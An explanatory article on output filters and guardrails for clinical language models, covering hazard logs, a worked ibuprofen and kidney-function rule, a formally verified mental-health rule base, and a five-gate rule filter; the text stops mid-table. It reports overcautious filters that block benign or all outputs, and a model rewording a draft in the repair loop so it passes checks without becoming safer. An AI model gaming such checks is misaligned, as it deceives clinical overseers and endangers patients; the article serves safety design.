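# Guardrails and Output Filters for Clinical Language Models: Design, Audit and Traceability

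## What a clinical guardrail is and where it sits

A clinical guardrail is software around a language model in a hospital or health service. It checks the model's input or output and determines what happens next. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow the text it has received. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. This definition covers both a short script that looks for drug names and a second language model that grades the first. The output filter is the part of the guardrail layer that examines the model's answer before it reaches a user.

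### What the models do, and why training leaves errors

Clinicians use language models largely to read patient records. At Duke University Health System, a tool called Scout answers clinicians' questions about a single patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users over 11 months. Users asked Scout to find facts in a chart, summarize admissions and draft notes. In an earlier randomized trial, Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and a manual review of 187 of its claims found no fabricated content. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so it avoids the riskiest kind of output.

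Other uses are closer to the clinical decision, such as decision support, in which a clinician asks a model how to manage a patient. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described a study of how model recommendations vary in difficult inpatient cases, and advised clinicians to treat a model as one perspective among many. Models also draft replies to patients, who lack the medical training to judge what they read. In *Language-Level Safety Risk in AI-Generated Patient-Facing Messages*, Tallman (2026) argues that health systems should check the wording of such drafts as part of their governance, but this advice is based on a feasibility simulation that still needs validation with several reviewers.

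Developers already train models to be accurate and careful. This changes how often a model errs, but a hospital cares whether the answer for each patient is correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) points out that one wrong numeric threshold or drug class can change a clinical decision, whatever the model's average score. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice, even strong models failed to recommend needed care, recommended unnecessary care, and changed their advice when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways.

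*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested five models without a guardrail on two sets of 200 clinical scenarios and counted the outputs that broke at least one safety rule. On the synthetic set, the share ranged from 6.5% for Gemma 4, a small Google model, to 65% for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model. On the set derived from hospital records, it ranged from 14% to 72.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2025, the shares were 11% and 16% respectively. Some violations were errors in format rather than medicine, so the figures overstate the danger to patients.

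More training does not reliably reduce violations. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 safety examples, its violation rate without a guardrail rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks. The training had damaged the model's ability to produce a structured summary that the rules required, and 400 extra examples of the correct format restored that ability. On a fourth benchmark, a fine-tuned version had a violation rate of 42%, compared with 87% for the original.

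Giving the model documents to work from, the other common remedy, also has limits. *Evidence-Graded Decision Authorization for Safe Clinical AI* compared three set-ups on 60 breast cancer cases. The rate of inferences that the evidence did not justify was 48.7% for the plain model, 47.7% for a model with retrieved documents, and 8.0% when a separate step authorized each claim against clinical rules. A language model did the scoring, with calibration by experts, so the exact size of that drop deserves some caution.

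A separate layer is also practical because a hospital that buys access to a closed commercial model can control what passes in and out but cannot inspect or alter the model's internals. Dong and colleagues trace the turn toward guardrails partly to that constraint.

### One request, from the patient's question to the log

In an invented example, a patient asks through a hospital's online portal what to take for a sore knee. The hospital's assistant, a language model connected to the patient record, drafts a reply suggesting ibuprofen, and a clinician will review it before it is sent. The patient's latest estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a blood-test estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, is 28. A healthy young adult's is usually above 90, and doctors class a value from 15 to 29 as a severe loss of function. The reply would be fine for most adults with a sore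 knee, but ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and this patient has little kidney function to spare.

An input check first screens the request for attempts to manipulate the model, questions outside the assistant's scope and signs of an emergency. The check usually has little information beyond the patient's message. It would not flag a question about knee pain.

The next step is retrieval, which searches the patient's record and copies parts of it into the text the model will receive. In principle the search has access to the whole chart, but it must select what to copy. A search on "knee pain" may return an orthopedic note and the medication list but omit the kidney results. The search may also be limited by date. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window. Yeh and colleagues report a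 median cost of $1.51 for a task over the full history and $0.13 for one over 30 days. Any result outside the window is unavailable to later steps that depend on retrieval.

The model then generates the draft from the retrieved text and what it learned in training. It has no access to facts that retrieval left out. Even if the retrieved text includes the eGFR, the model can fail to use it.

The output filter receives the draft, and its designers choose what else it receives. In this case, that choice decides the outcome. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,001 prescription scenarios, uses nearly the same example: 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has renal impairment or takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Khosravi and colleagues write the conventional guardrail as a function of the prescription alone, *f*(*Q*), which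 gives the same text the same verdict for every patient. Such a filter can stop the ibuprofen reply only by stopping it for everybody. Their alternative is *f*(*P*, *Q*), where *P* is a profile of 20 clinical attributes such as age, allergies, organ function and current drugs. Access to the profile is necessary but far from enough. When they tested models without extra training, including medical models, removing the profile hardly changed the models' accuracy.

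*Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024) proposed an early design with an input check, retrieval, generation and a validation step. The validation step extracts drug names and medical terms from the draft and looks them up in a knowledge base. If a term isn't recognized, the draft goes back to the model for correction. This would catch an invented drug but miss the ibuprofen case, because ibuprofen is a real drug. The design also retrieved information from sources such as the US Food and Drug Administration's drug database and PubMed, a literature index, rather than from the patient's chart.

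If the verdict lets the draft through, it appears on the clinician's screen. The clinician has medical training, easy access to the full chart and perhaps some memory of the patient, so this is where the draft can get its best-informed review. But the screen usually does not show which parts of the record the retrieval step skipped or which checks ran. Citations help the clinician check only the claims that are in the text. In Scout, selecting a citation opens the source note or lab value, but if the draft omits an eGFR, there is no citation to select.

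The clinician sends the reply, edits it or discards it. The system records that action but not the reasoning behind it. Unless the hospital has arranged to capture more, the record of a reply sent unchanged is the same whether the clinician checked the kidney results or only glanced at the reply. Finally, the system writes a log entry. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a standard format of nine fields for these entries. An entry can contain only what the earlier steps pass to it, so information about what happens to the patient afterwards must come from another source.

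### The four verdicts

The filter's decision on an output is called its verdict. Allow passes the draft on unchanged. Repair returns it to the model with an instruction about what to fix, and the new version goes through the checks again. Block withholds the draft. Escalate withholds it and sends the case to a clinician. In the portal case, where a clinician reads every draft anyway, allow gives the clinician a finished reply and a send button, while escalate gives them only the patient's question and, ideally, a reason for the hold.

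Several checks may fire on the same draft, so a filter needs an order of priority. In Wu and colleagues' five-gate rule filter, block overrides escalate, escalate overrides repair, and a draft passes only if it clears every gate. The filter tries at most two repairs and then escalates. If the model has retrieved data under the wrong patient's identifier, the filter blocks the draft without attempting a repair.

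Other systems use different verdicts. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions by querying a clinical database. Its verdicts are accept, repair and abstain, and it allows only one repair. The checking model cannot write in a corrected number. It can only send an instruction, after which the answering model must run a new query and pass all the checks again. This prevents the checking model from inserting a plausible but invented figure.

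Cautious verdicts can also make a system useless. The supervisory layer in *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical tasks, approved none of 674 test transactions, mostly because of medium-severity findings about whether proposals were grounded in their sources. The paper treats its reported precision as a matter of calibration, not an estimate of safety. That seems right, because the quality of a system's approvals can't be judged when it approves nothing.

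### Measuring a filter

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it lets through. Either figure alone means little, because a filter that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. In the test by Khosravi and colleagues, ShieldGemma-9B, a general-purpose safety model from Google, flagged 93.4% of the unsafe prescriptions before any extra training, but it also flagged 60.9% of the safe ones, for a specificity of about 39%.

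Nobody can guarantee, for every possible policy, a filter that blocks every output that breaks the policy and allows all others. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a proof for models that can produce any finite string of text. Such a filter is possible for a given policy exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks that policy. For some policies the algorithm is easy to write, as with a ban on naming any drug from a fixed list. However, nobody has stated "Give no harmful advice" precisely enough for an algorithm to apply it. According to the same paper, a guardrail can also create risk through what it excludes. A clinical example is a patient who gets no answer about a dangerous symptom.

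The violation rate is the share of outputs that break at least one of the filter's stated rules. Wu and colleagues report it in two forms. The deploy rate counts violations in what reaches the user, with a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replacing any output the filter withheld. The strict rate also counts the withheld outputs as violations. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the synthetic scenarios, with repair and their structured recovery prompts switched on, the deploy rate was 2.5% and the strict rate was 49.5%, because the filter withheld about half of the outputs. When the researchers switched off the handoff to a clinician and scored the original outputs, the deploy rate also rose to 49.5%, so much of the system's apparent safety came from the clinician who received the escalated cases.

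A confidence interval is the range of true values that remain plausible given a limited sample. At the 95% level, about 95 of 100 repeated studies would produce a range containing the true value. Zero violations in 200 outputs, for example, gives an interval from 0 to 1.9%, so "0.0%" in such a table is compatible with a true rate of nearly one violation in fifty.

The violation rate measures only compliance with rules, which is its most important limit. Wu and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, and its deploy rate behind the filter was 0.0%. An emergency physician reviewed 50 cases without knowing the verdicts and rated 5 of the 30 allowed outputs as potentially harmful, two of them at catastrophic severity. The errors included misread lab results, a missed acute neurological presentation and an inappropriate drug recommendation,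 the same type of error as the ibuprofen reply. None of the 20 withheld cases was harmful, but all 20 lacked critical information because the patient would have received only the fixed message. The estimated rate of potential harm among allowed outputs, 16.7%, is imprecise because it rests on one reviewer and 30 outputs, with an interval from 7.3% to 33.6%.

### Auditability and traceability

Auditability means that someone other than the builder can check how the filter decides and how well it works. Traceability means that someone can follow a single past output back to the inputs, model, rules and people that produced it. People often use the words together, but a system can easily have one property without the other.

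A filter can be auditable even if individual replies can't be traced. Suppose the hospital publishes its filter's rules and test cases, and an outside pharmacist reruns the tests and gets the same results. The patient with an eGFR of 28 then takes the ibuprofen and ends up in the emergency department. If the hospital has kept no record of individual replies, nobody can establish whether retrieval supplied the kidney result, which version of the rules ran that day, or who sent the reply.

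In the reverse case, the hospital has stored everything about the reply: the question, the retrieved eGFR, the draft, the filter's "allow" verdict and the name of the clinician who sent it. The filter, though, is a vendor's closed model that returns only a score. The hospital can reconstruct the afternoon minute by minute, but no outsider can determine why the score was low or how many similar drafts the filter passes each week.

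Real systems show the same split. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a clinician-written rule base for mental-health chatbots that is highly auditable because a reviewer can recompute each decision from a named rule and sixteen facts. The paper notes that this does not establish that the rules are clinically valid. Scout began with traceability, and Duke ties each task to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. Even so, Duke's security review in early 2026 found that the audit logs needed to be independently verifiable, so the developers routed prompts and responses into the health system's separate log index.

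*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Chinese medical model of the same name, defines auditability as the ability of clinicians and governance teams to verify that responses follow explicit safety and ethics checks, to locate failures in risk categories, and to quantify the worst behavior under deliberate misuse. In practice this means benchmark scores for a trained model. The model scored 81.3 on the developers' MedSafety test and 80.7 on MedEthics, while its base model scored 65.3 and 64.7. The training data covered nine safety dimensions and eleven ethical ones, the same numbers as the two benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect practice on the developers' own scheme. The improvement was smaller on MedSafetyBench, a test of harmful requests where lower scores are safer, from 1.33 to 1.10.

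Ding and colleagues use "traceability" to mean the history of the training material. A team of 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 candidate questions with worked reasoning and kept 311,088, with rubric scores and edit histories attached. Ding and colleagues state that this record does not link an individual answer to its evidence. If SafeMed-R1 had drafted the ibuprofen reply, the hospital could use the record to look up how physicians had graded a training question about painkillers and kidneys, but not to find out whether the model had received this patient's eGFR.

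## Turning clinical hazards into rules a program can check

A filter can stop only what its designers have described, so before writing any code, they list the ways an output could hurt a patient. Medical device engineers keep such a list in a hazard log. Each row describes one hazard, how severe and likely the harm is, what the team has done about it, and who is responsible for the remaining risk.

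ISO 14971, now in its third edition (2019), is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) adds DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. Their current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, DCB0129 covers only risks to patients, while ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and the environment. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer compiles a risk management file. DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a safety case report, which a clinical safety officer reviews.

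Both English standards predate clinical language models. NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI, and all 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named AI governance as a gap. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. For now, a hospital can use their procedure but must identify the AI-specific hazards itself.

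### Filling in the hazard log

A pharmacist, a nurse who answers patient messages and a developer might read a few hundred sample drafts from the portal assistant and write down everything that could go wrong. A draft could recommend a drug that is unsafe for this patient, give a tenfold overdose, quote another patient's results, or reassure someone who is describing a stroke. The filter's own mistakes belong in the log too, because if it holds a reply over a weekend, the patient with the sore knee may buy ibuprofen at a supermarket.

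The team then rates each hazard. One NHS severity scale classes the death or permanent life-changing incapacity of one patient as "major". A severe injury with quick recovery expected is "considerable" if it affects one patient and major if it affects several. Software can easily harm several patients, because a faulty prompt or rule can produce the same bad advice for many people before anyone notices. Ibuprofen could cause permanent kidney failure in a patient with an eGFR of 28, so the cautious rating is major.

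A rough number is more useful than an adjective for describing a hazard's likelihood. Suppose the assistant drafts 20,000 replies a month, 400 of them recommend ibuprofen, and 1% of those 400 are for patients with an eGFR below 30. That makes four dangerous drafts a month before the clinician's review.

The team next chooses a control, using the order of preference in ISO 14971, which is to design the hazard out if possible, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. Forbidding the assistant to name any drug would remove this hazard but make the assistant much less useful. A warning on the clinician's screen works only if a busy clinician reads it. The team therefore chooses a protective measure, a rule in the output filter that checks the draft against the patient's kidney function.

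Finally, somebody has to own the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls. One NHS hazard log has a column for this owner. The document describing the log also provides for risk that the supplier transfers to the organization installing the product. A hospital that buys a filter should therefore read the vendor's log to find out which risks the vendor has transferred to it.

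With invented entries under the main headings of that log, the ibuprofen row could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Draft recommends ibuprofen to a patient with severe loss of kidney function |
| Possible causes | Retrieval omits the eGFR, or the model ignores it |
| Potential clinical impact | Temporary or permanent kidney failure |
| Existing control | A clinician reads each draft before sending it |
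| Rating before the new control | Major; about four drafts a month |
| Proposed control | Kidney rule in the output filter |
| Rating after the new control | Major; under one draft a month, if testing confirms it |
| Owner of the residual risk | The lead pharmacist, by name |
| Status | Open until the test results are in |

The rule lowers the likelihood but leaves the severity alone, since a dangerous draft that slips through is as dangerous as before.

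### Writing the ibuprofen rule

A working filter needs many rules (Wu and colleagues' five-gate filter has fifteen), but one is enough to show their form. The numbers below are illustrative and not dosing guidance.

```
Applies when:  the draft advises the patient to take ibuprofen
Exceptions:    skin gels, which have a rule of their own;
               a kidney specialist approved ibuprofen for this
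               patient within the last 90 days

eGFR below 30, result of any age               ->  escalate
eGFR 30 or above, result under 12 months old   ->  no objection
anything else                                  ->  escalate
```

The program needs to know whether the draft advises taking ibuprofen, and in what form. It also needs the patient's record for the latest eGFR, its date, and any approval from a specialist. The program should fetch the eGFR directly from the laboratory system. If it relied on retrieved text, it could not distinguish a result the search had skipped from a test nobody had done.

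The program can get each fact wrong in a different way. The model may write "Advil", "Nurofen" or "an anti-inflammatory from the pharmacy". Some laboratories report a healthy eGFR as ">60" instead of an exact figure, so a program that expects a plain number would escalate the replies to the healthiest patients.

The eGFR threshold of 30 is the upper edge of the severe category. A hospital's pharmacists would have to confirm it against the drug's label and current kidney guidance, and they might want a second, higher threshold for long courses. "No objection" means only that the patient's eGFR passed this rule. A patient with an eGFR of 74 who takes warfarin would pass, but still needs a different rule for the warfarin risk.

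Escalate suits this case better than the other verdicts. A block would leave the patient without an answer. A repair might replace ibuprofen with naproxen, a related drug that poses a similar kidney risk but that this rule does not cover.

The same draft gets different verdicts depending on what the laboratory system holds:

| Latest eGFR | Age of the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 weeks | Escalate: below the threshold |
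| 74 | 3 weeks | No objection |
| 28 | 3 years | Escalate: old, but low |
| 74 | 3 years | Escalate: too old to rely on |
| None | – | Escalate: unknown |

Kidney function lost to chronic disease seldom returns, so a low result counts against ibuprofen even if it is old. An old normal result does not count in the drug's favor, because the patient's kidneys may have declined since the test.

The last two rows of the table follow a fail-closed policy, in which the program treats an unknown fact as if it had the more dangerous value. This protects patients with undiagnosed kidney disease. But many healthy 30-year-olds have no recent kidney test, and the rule would send every one of them with a sore knee to a clinician. The hospital could instead escalate an unknown result only for patients who are over 65, have diabetes or take blood-pressure drugs. That would save clinicians a lot of time but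 occasionally miss a young patient with silent kidney disease. The owner of the risk should choose between these policies, ideally with figures for both needless escalations and missed cases.

### A verified rule base for mental-health chatbots

Such figures exist for one set of rules in another field. The October 2026 study *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* built a filter for mental-health chatbots around four checks. The research team drafted them from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the team, corrected and finalized them:

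- If the message signals a crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services.
- If the person's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must not name a medication and also give a dose or an instruction to take it.
- If the conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behavior or give a numeric target, such as a calorie count.

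If the referral check fails, the program adds a line to the reply, but if any other check fails, it replaces the reply with a fallback message. The medication check doesn't use any facts about the patient's health, so it would block the ibuprofen reply for everyone.

The program computes the checks from sixteen facts. Seven concern the user's message: whether it indicates a crisis, shows acute distress, mentions lethal means or asks about medication quantities, plus the level of distress, the level of impairment and the context of the conversation. The other nine are whether the reply contains any crisis resource, a recognized crisis number, a referral, a medication name, a dose, an instruction to take a drug, a numeric target, an affirmation of the behavior, or a validation of the user's emotion. The program records emotional validation only for auditors and doesn't use it in any verdict.

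Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, reads the exchange and answers all sixteen questions in one call. Ordinary code then searches the reply for 988 and 911 and overwrites the model's answer about recognized crisis numbers with the result. The other fifteen answers depend on the model. Fixed code applies the rules to the answers, so the same answers always give the same verdict. The rules fail closed, treating undetermined distress as high and an undetermined context as self-harm.

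The researchers also verified the rules formally, which means proving that a property holds for every possible input instead of testing a sample. They used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to prove seven properties. One is that a conversation about disordered eating never triggers the requirement to give a crisis number unless it reaches crisis level, an exception that one of the clinicians wrote. A separate program tested all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that every check can fire, that each combination leads to exactly one outcome, and that a reply passes only when no check fires. After a clinician changes a rule, the team can rerun the proofs in seconds.

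Proofs of this kind catch contradictions and gaps between rules, which clinicians can easily introduce when they revise a rule base over months. The proofs cover only the rules, so Z3 would prove the same seven properties even if the language model got every fact wrong.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same Llama model the same rules as text and had it judge the exchanges directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. The judge's most striking error was to require a crisis number from 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911. When used as a fact extractor, the same model detected a recognized number in 54 of those 55 replies, so it could find the number but did not apply the rule correctly. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the judge did not receive the result of the text search.

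The judge did better than the rule base on other measures. Among 81 exchanges in which the clinicians' labels implied no violation of the crisis rule, the judge raised 23 false alarms and the rule base raised 39. In a sample of 50 plainly benign conversations, the judge blocked 4 and the rule base blocked 22. Each missed 2 of 13 real violations, but 13 is too few for a useful comparison. The judge was also faster, taking about 4 seconds per conversation compared with 14 for the rule base.

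The rule base's most serious drawback appeared on 500 health prompts from an over-refusal benchmark. These prompts sound risky, but most of a panel of guard models had classified them as harmless. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions for the fact extractor, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Because each verdict traces to named facts, the researchers could find the cause of the increase. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed one outcome in 500, while applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 blocks, close to the 80 produced by both changes together. A narrower definition of acute distress had led the model to leave that fact undetermined in 56 conversations, and the fail-closed policy blocked the replies in all 56. A hospital should therefore retest its filter after rewording an extraction question, just as it would after changing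 a rule.

Only 56 other replies, 11% of the total, passed unchanged. Most of the rest had a referral line added, nearly always because the model could not determine the person's distress or impairment. The researchers also calculated how other policies would have handled the same facts. Treating unknowns as harmless would have cut the blocks to 24. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a human reviewer would have diverted 431 of the 500. The clinicians kept the cautious policy after seeing its drawbacks, although the researchers have no evidence on whether it catches crises that the alternatives would miss.

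The researchers write that clinicians would have to label each extracted fact before the guardrail could be shown to be clinically valid, and that the system is not ready for users. The rules also rest on limited clinical opinion. The two clinicians agreed only moderately on when the crisis check was relevant, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 over 94 messages (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For 52 of those messages, the reference labels follow the more experienced clinician wherever the two differed. Disagreement over one message raised the question of whether self-injury without suicidal intent should trigger a crisis number. A clinician decided in writing that it should, and the decision became part of the rule.

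### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

Some hazards cannot be turned into exact rules. In the technical report *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long prove that a guard can avoid both misses and false alarms if and only if an algorithm can decide the policy.

If an algorithm can decide the policy, a guard can run it and make no errors. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists and someone wants to know whether a text is forbidden. Because the model can write any finite text, they can run it on one prompt after another, with every possible setting of its random choices, until it produces that text. They then give the guard the prompt and the text, and the verdict shows whether the text is forbidden. A perfect guard therefore provides a way to decide the policy, so if no algorithm can decide the policy, no perfect guard can exist. Every guard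 for such a policy errs on infinitely many texts, since engineers could correct a finite number of errors with a list and make the guard perfect. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must then also block infinitely many permitted texts.

The rule "no dose above the labelled maximum" can be made decidable. The team writes a table of drugs and their maximum daily doses, defines which phrases count as a dose, and has the program multiply the amount by the frequency and compare the result with the table. Every text then gets a definite answer, but the rule misses some dangerous replies. The program may not count "a couple of tablets whenever it hurts" as a dose, and it passes the ibuprofen reply because the dose is ordinary, even though that dose endangers this patient.

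"No misleading advice" has no comparable definition. Whether advice misleads depends on what is medically true, what the text leaves out and what the reader already believes. The theorem applies only once someone has turned the policy into a definite set of forbidden texts, so it does not prove that "no misleading advice" is undecidable. Even a precise definition may not make a policy enforceable. "No false statements of arithmetic" is precise, but Amer and colleagues, building on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, show that no algorithm can enforce it exactly. They prove a similar result for messages that lead a recipient to a harmful act, but they assume a recipient that carries out any program flawlessly with unlimited time and memory, and they do not extend the result to persuading people.

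The theorem also implies nothing about how often a filter errs in practice, because it covers all possible texts, most of which a model will never write. Suppose a finite list covers 99.9% of what an assistant produces. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on that list lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that the theorem sets no minimum on average error, though for an undecidable policy no general method can separate permitted from forbidden texts on every such list. If the assistant's replies have a maximum length, it has only finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

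A low average error protects less against someone who deliberately searches for errors. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend writing a requirement about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, and saying who reviews the errors. In the hazard log, the row for misleading advice would then list a measured rate as its residual risk, a named owner, and clinician review among its controls.

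Controlling an action instead of judging a text can sometimes give an exact guarantee. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that observes every action a program takes, and can stop any of them, can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. The portal software can therefore guarantee that no reply leaves until a clinician has pressed "send", but not that the clinician has read the draft.

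## Filtering outputs with fixed rules

A rule gate is a check in fixed code, so it always gives the same result for the same input. In an August 2026 preprint, Wu and colleagues at Duke University described a filter made entirely of rule gates and tested it on six language models. Most of its rules rely on a form that the model fills in about its own answer, whereas the kidney rule in the previous section uses data from the laboratory system. Many of the filter's strengths and weaknesses result from this reliance on the model's description of its own answer.

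### The safety card

With each answer, the model must return a safety card, a short record in JSON, which is a text format that programs can read field by field. The card has seven fields. For the portal assistant's reply about the sore knee, it might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
action_class:            A2
confidence:              high
missing_required_info:   none
escalation_recommended:  no
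risk_flags:              none
tools_used:              medication list, clinic notes
tool_patient_id:         40817
```

The action class is the type of answer, ranked from A0 to A7 by increasing clinical specificity. A1 is asking for clarification, A2 is giving general education, A5 is telling the patient to seek care, A6 is recommending a treatment and A7 is giving a diagnosis.

The card turns prose into values that ordinary code can compare. The drawback is that the model describes its own work. If it did not notice that the kidney result was absent, it is unlikely to list that result as missing, and the rules that depend on the field will not be triggered. The mental-health filter had a similar weakness because a model supplied fifteen of its sixteen facts, but it used a separate call to read the finished exchange.

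### The five gates

The schema gate runs first and checks only that the card is valid JSON with all seven fields. A malformed card triggers a repair, but the other gates still run and add any further violations to the repair instruction.

The authority gate has three rules, which keep the model within its clinical role. The first is that an answer on the patient-facing channel may not recommend a treatment or give a diagnosis. The second is that an A5 answer must tell the patient to seek care, which the code checks by looking for one of 14 phrases. The third rule compares the declared class with the text. It uses search patterns to find doses, prescribing language and definite diagnoses, so an answer labelled as general education fails if it includes a specific dose. This gives the filter some protection against a card that misdescribes its answer.

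The completeness gate has four rules about missing or doubtful information:

- The model may not recommend a treatment or give a diagnosis while its card lists required information as missing.
- If confidence is low and the class is A3 or above, the answer must escalate.
- If the inputs contradict each other, the answer must ask for clarification or escalate.
- If the clinical data may be out of date, the answer must mention this before acting on them. (Code can compute the age of a result from its timestamp, which is safer than leaving the arithmetic to the model.)

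The tool gate has two rules. A treatment recommendation or diagnosis needs at least one piece of evidence that a tool has verified, and any tool call must concern the right patient.

The consistency gate, which Wu and colleagues call metamorphic, compares the model's answers to two versions of the same scenario. If the second version leaves out information, the second answer must not be more specific. If it contains a contradiction, the model must not proceed as though the inputs agreed. Switching to the patient-facing channel must remove the classes of answer that the channel forbids, and lower confidence must not make the model less likely to recommend escalation. *Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations*, a simulation of emergency care, found frequent similar failures in a model with a "lean" persona, which recommended fewer tests. These four rules need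 a pair of answers, so they suit testing better than live use, where the assistant writes one draft for one patient.

The fifteenth rule limits the number of repairs.

### The wrong-patient check

The wrong-patient rule is the only rule in the filter that blocks directly. The code compares the patient identifier in the tool call with the one in the current session, and any difference triggers the rule. Wu and colleagues reason that an action on the wrong patient's record is irreversible, so the model should not get another attempt.

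Language models seldom detect mismatched patient details in records. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, Klang and colleagues (2025) gave six models batches of ten emergency-department records from a single patient. The models had to copy diagnosis codes into the chart and could write "UNKNOWN" if uncertain. In some batches, the researchers had swapped one record's header for another patient's, changed one digit of the record number, or altered the age. Across 1.2 million tool calls, the models mostly copied the codes despite these changes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged a swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never detected the subtler changes. Newer models may do better, but a fixed rule that compares two identifiers takes almost no computation and works equally well for any model.

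The Duke rule would still miss some of the errors in that experiment. If someone has filed another patient's lab report in the requested patient's chart, the tool call has the right identifier and the check passes. To catch this, the code would have to check the patient identifiers inside each retrieved document, preferably more than one per document. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has long asked staff to use at least two patient identifiers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites this goal in its study of errors by clinical agents.

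A hospital can also have software, rather than the model, supply the patient identifier. In Scale AI's *clinicare bench*, a test environment with records of 364,627 patients, agents get their data through tools that each cover one patient's chart. If the portal software opened such a tool whenever a patient logged in, the model would not need to supply an identifier and so could not supply the wrong one.

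### The ibuprofen draft at the gates

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen up to three times a day" and comes with the card above. It passes the schema gate. At the authority gate, a search pattern finds the dose, which does not fit the label A2, and the filter sends the draft for repair. It would do the same for a healthy 30-year-old, because the rule applies to doses regardless of kidney function.

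The model then rewrites the sentence as "Many people with knee pain find ibuprofen helpful." Without the dose, the text now passes as general education unless the hospital's search patterns are very broad. The completeness gate passes because no information is missing from the card, and the tool gate passes because the patient is the right one. The consistency gate does not run because there is no second answer to compare. The filter allows the draft, and the reviewing clinician receives a reply that still suggests ibuprofen to a patient with an eGFR of 28.

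The hospital might instead treat the draft as clinician-facing, because a clinician reads it first. The model could then label the original draft A6 without breaking an authority rule. The draft would pass if the card listed nothing as missing and a tool had verified one piece of evidence. A medication list might be enough evidence.

None of the fifteen rules compares a drug with a kidney result, but the hospital could add the kidney rule from the previous section as a sixteenth. This draft fits well in the "unsafe remote dosing" category of *MedFailBench* (2026), a set of safety tests by clinicians. The category covers answers that imply a change of medication when the facts needed to judge it are missing.

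### The repair loop

To repair an output, the software sends the model the instructions attached to the broken rules all at once. It attempts at most two repairs before it escalates.

*CareGuardAI* (2026) also caps the loop. It revises an answer until two risk scores fall below set thresholds. If they are still too high after a fixed number of rounds, it sends the case to a fallback or escalates it. The cap keeps the patient from waiting through repeated failures. It also limits the model's chances of finding wording that passes the checks without being safer, as happened in the ibuprofen case.

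When the Duke system withholds a draft, the fixed message that replaces it contains nothing about the case. *DxDirector*, which works through a diagnosis step by step, instead stops and shows the clinician a card with the main complaint, the latest facts and the thresholds the case has crossed, then waits for a physician to acknowledge it. In the knee case, a line reading "eGFR 28, three weeks old, threshold 30" would give the clinician most of the information they need.

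### Results on six models

Wu and colleagues used two sets of 200 scenarios each. The synthetic set has 25 scenarios in each of eight categories of harm, such as failing to recognize an emergency. Experts wrote ten cases per category, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, expanded them into variants. The other set comes from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV-Ext database. Each of the five models ran with no filter, with a filter that only blocks, with repair, and with repair plus "structured recovery prompts" that guide the model back to the card's format.

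The researchers scored each filtered run twice, once with the handoff on, with the fixed message replacing withheld drafts, and once with it off. No clinician handled any cases in these runs, so the scores with the handoff on assume that whoever takes over the withheld cases makes no mistakes.

On the synthetic set, with repair switched on, the results were:

| Model | Violations, no filter | Violations, handoff on | Drafts allowed | Violations, handoff off | Successful repairs |
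|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 21 of 22 |
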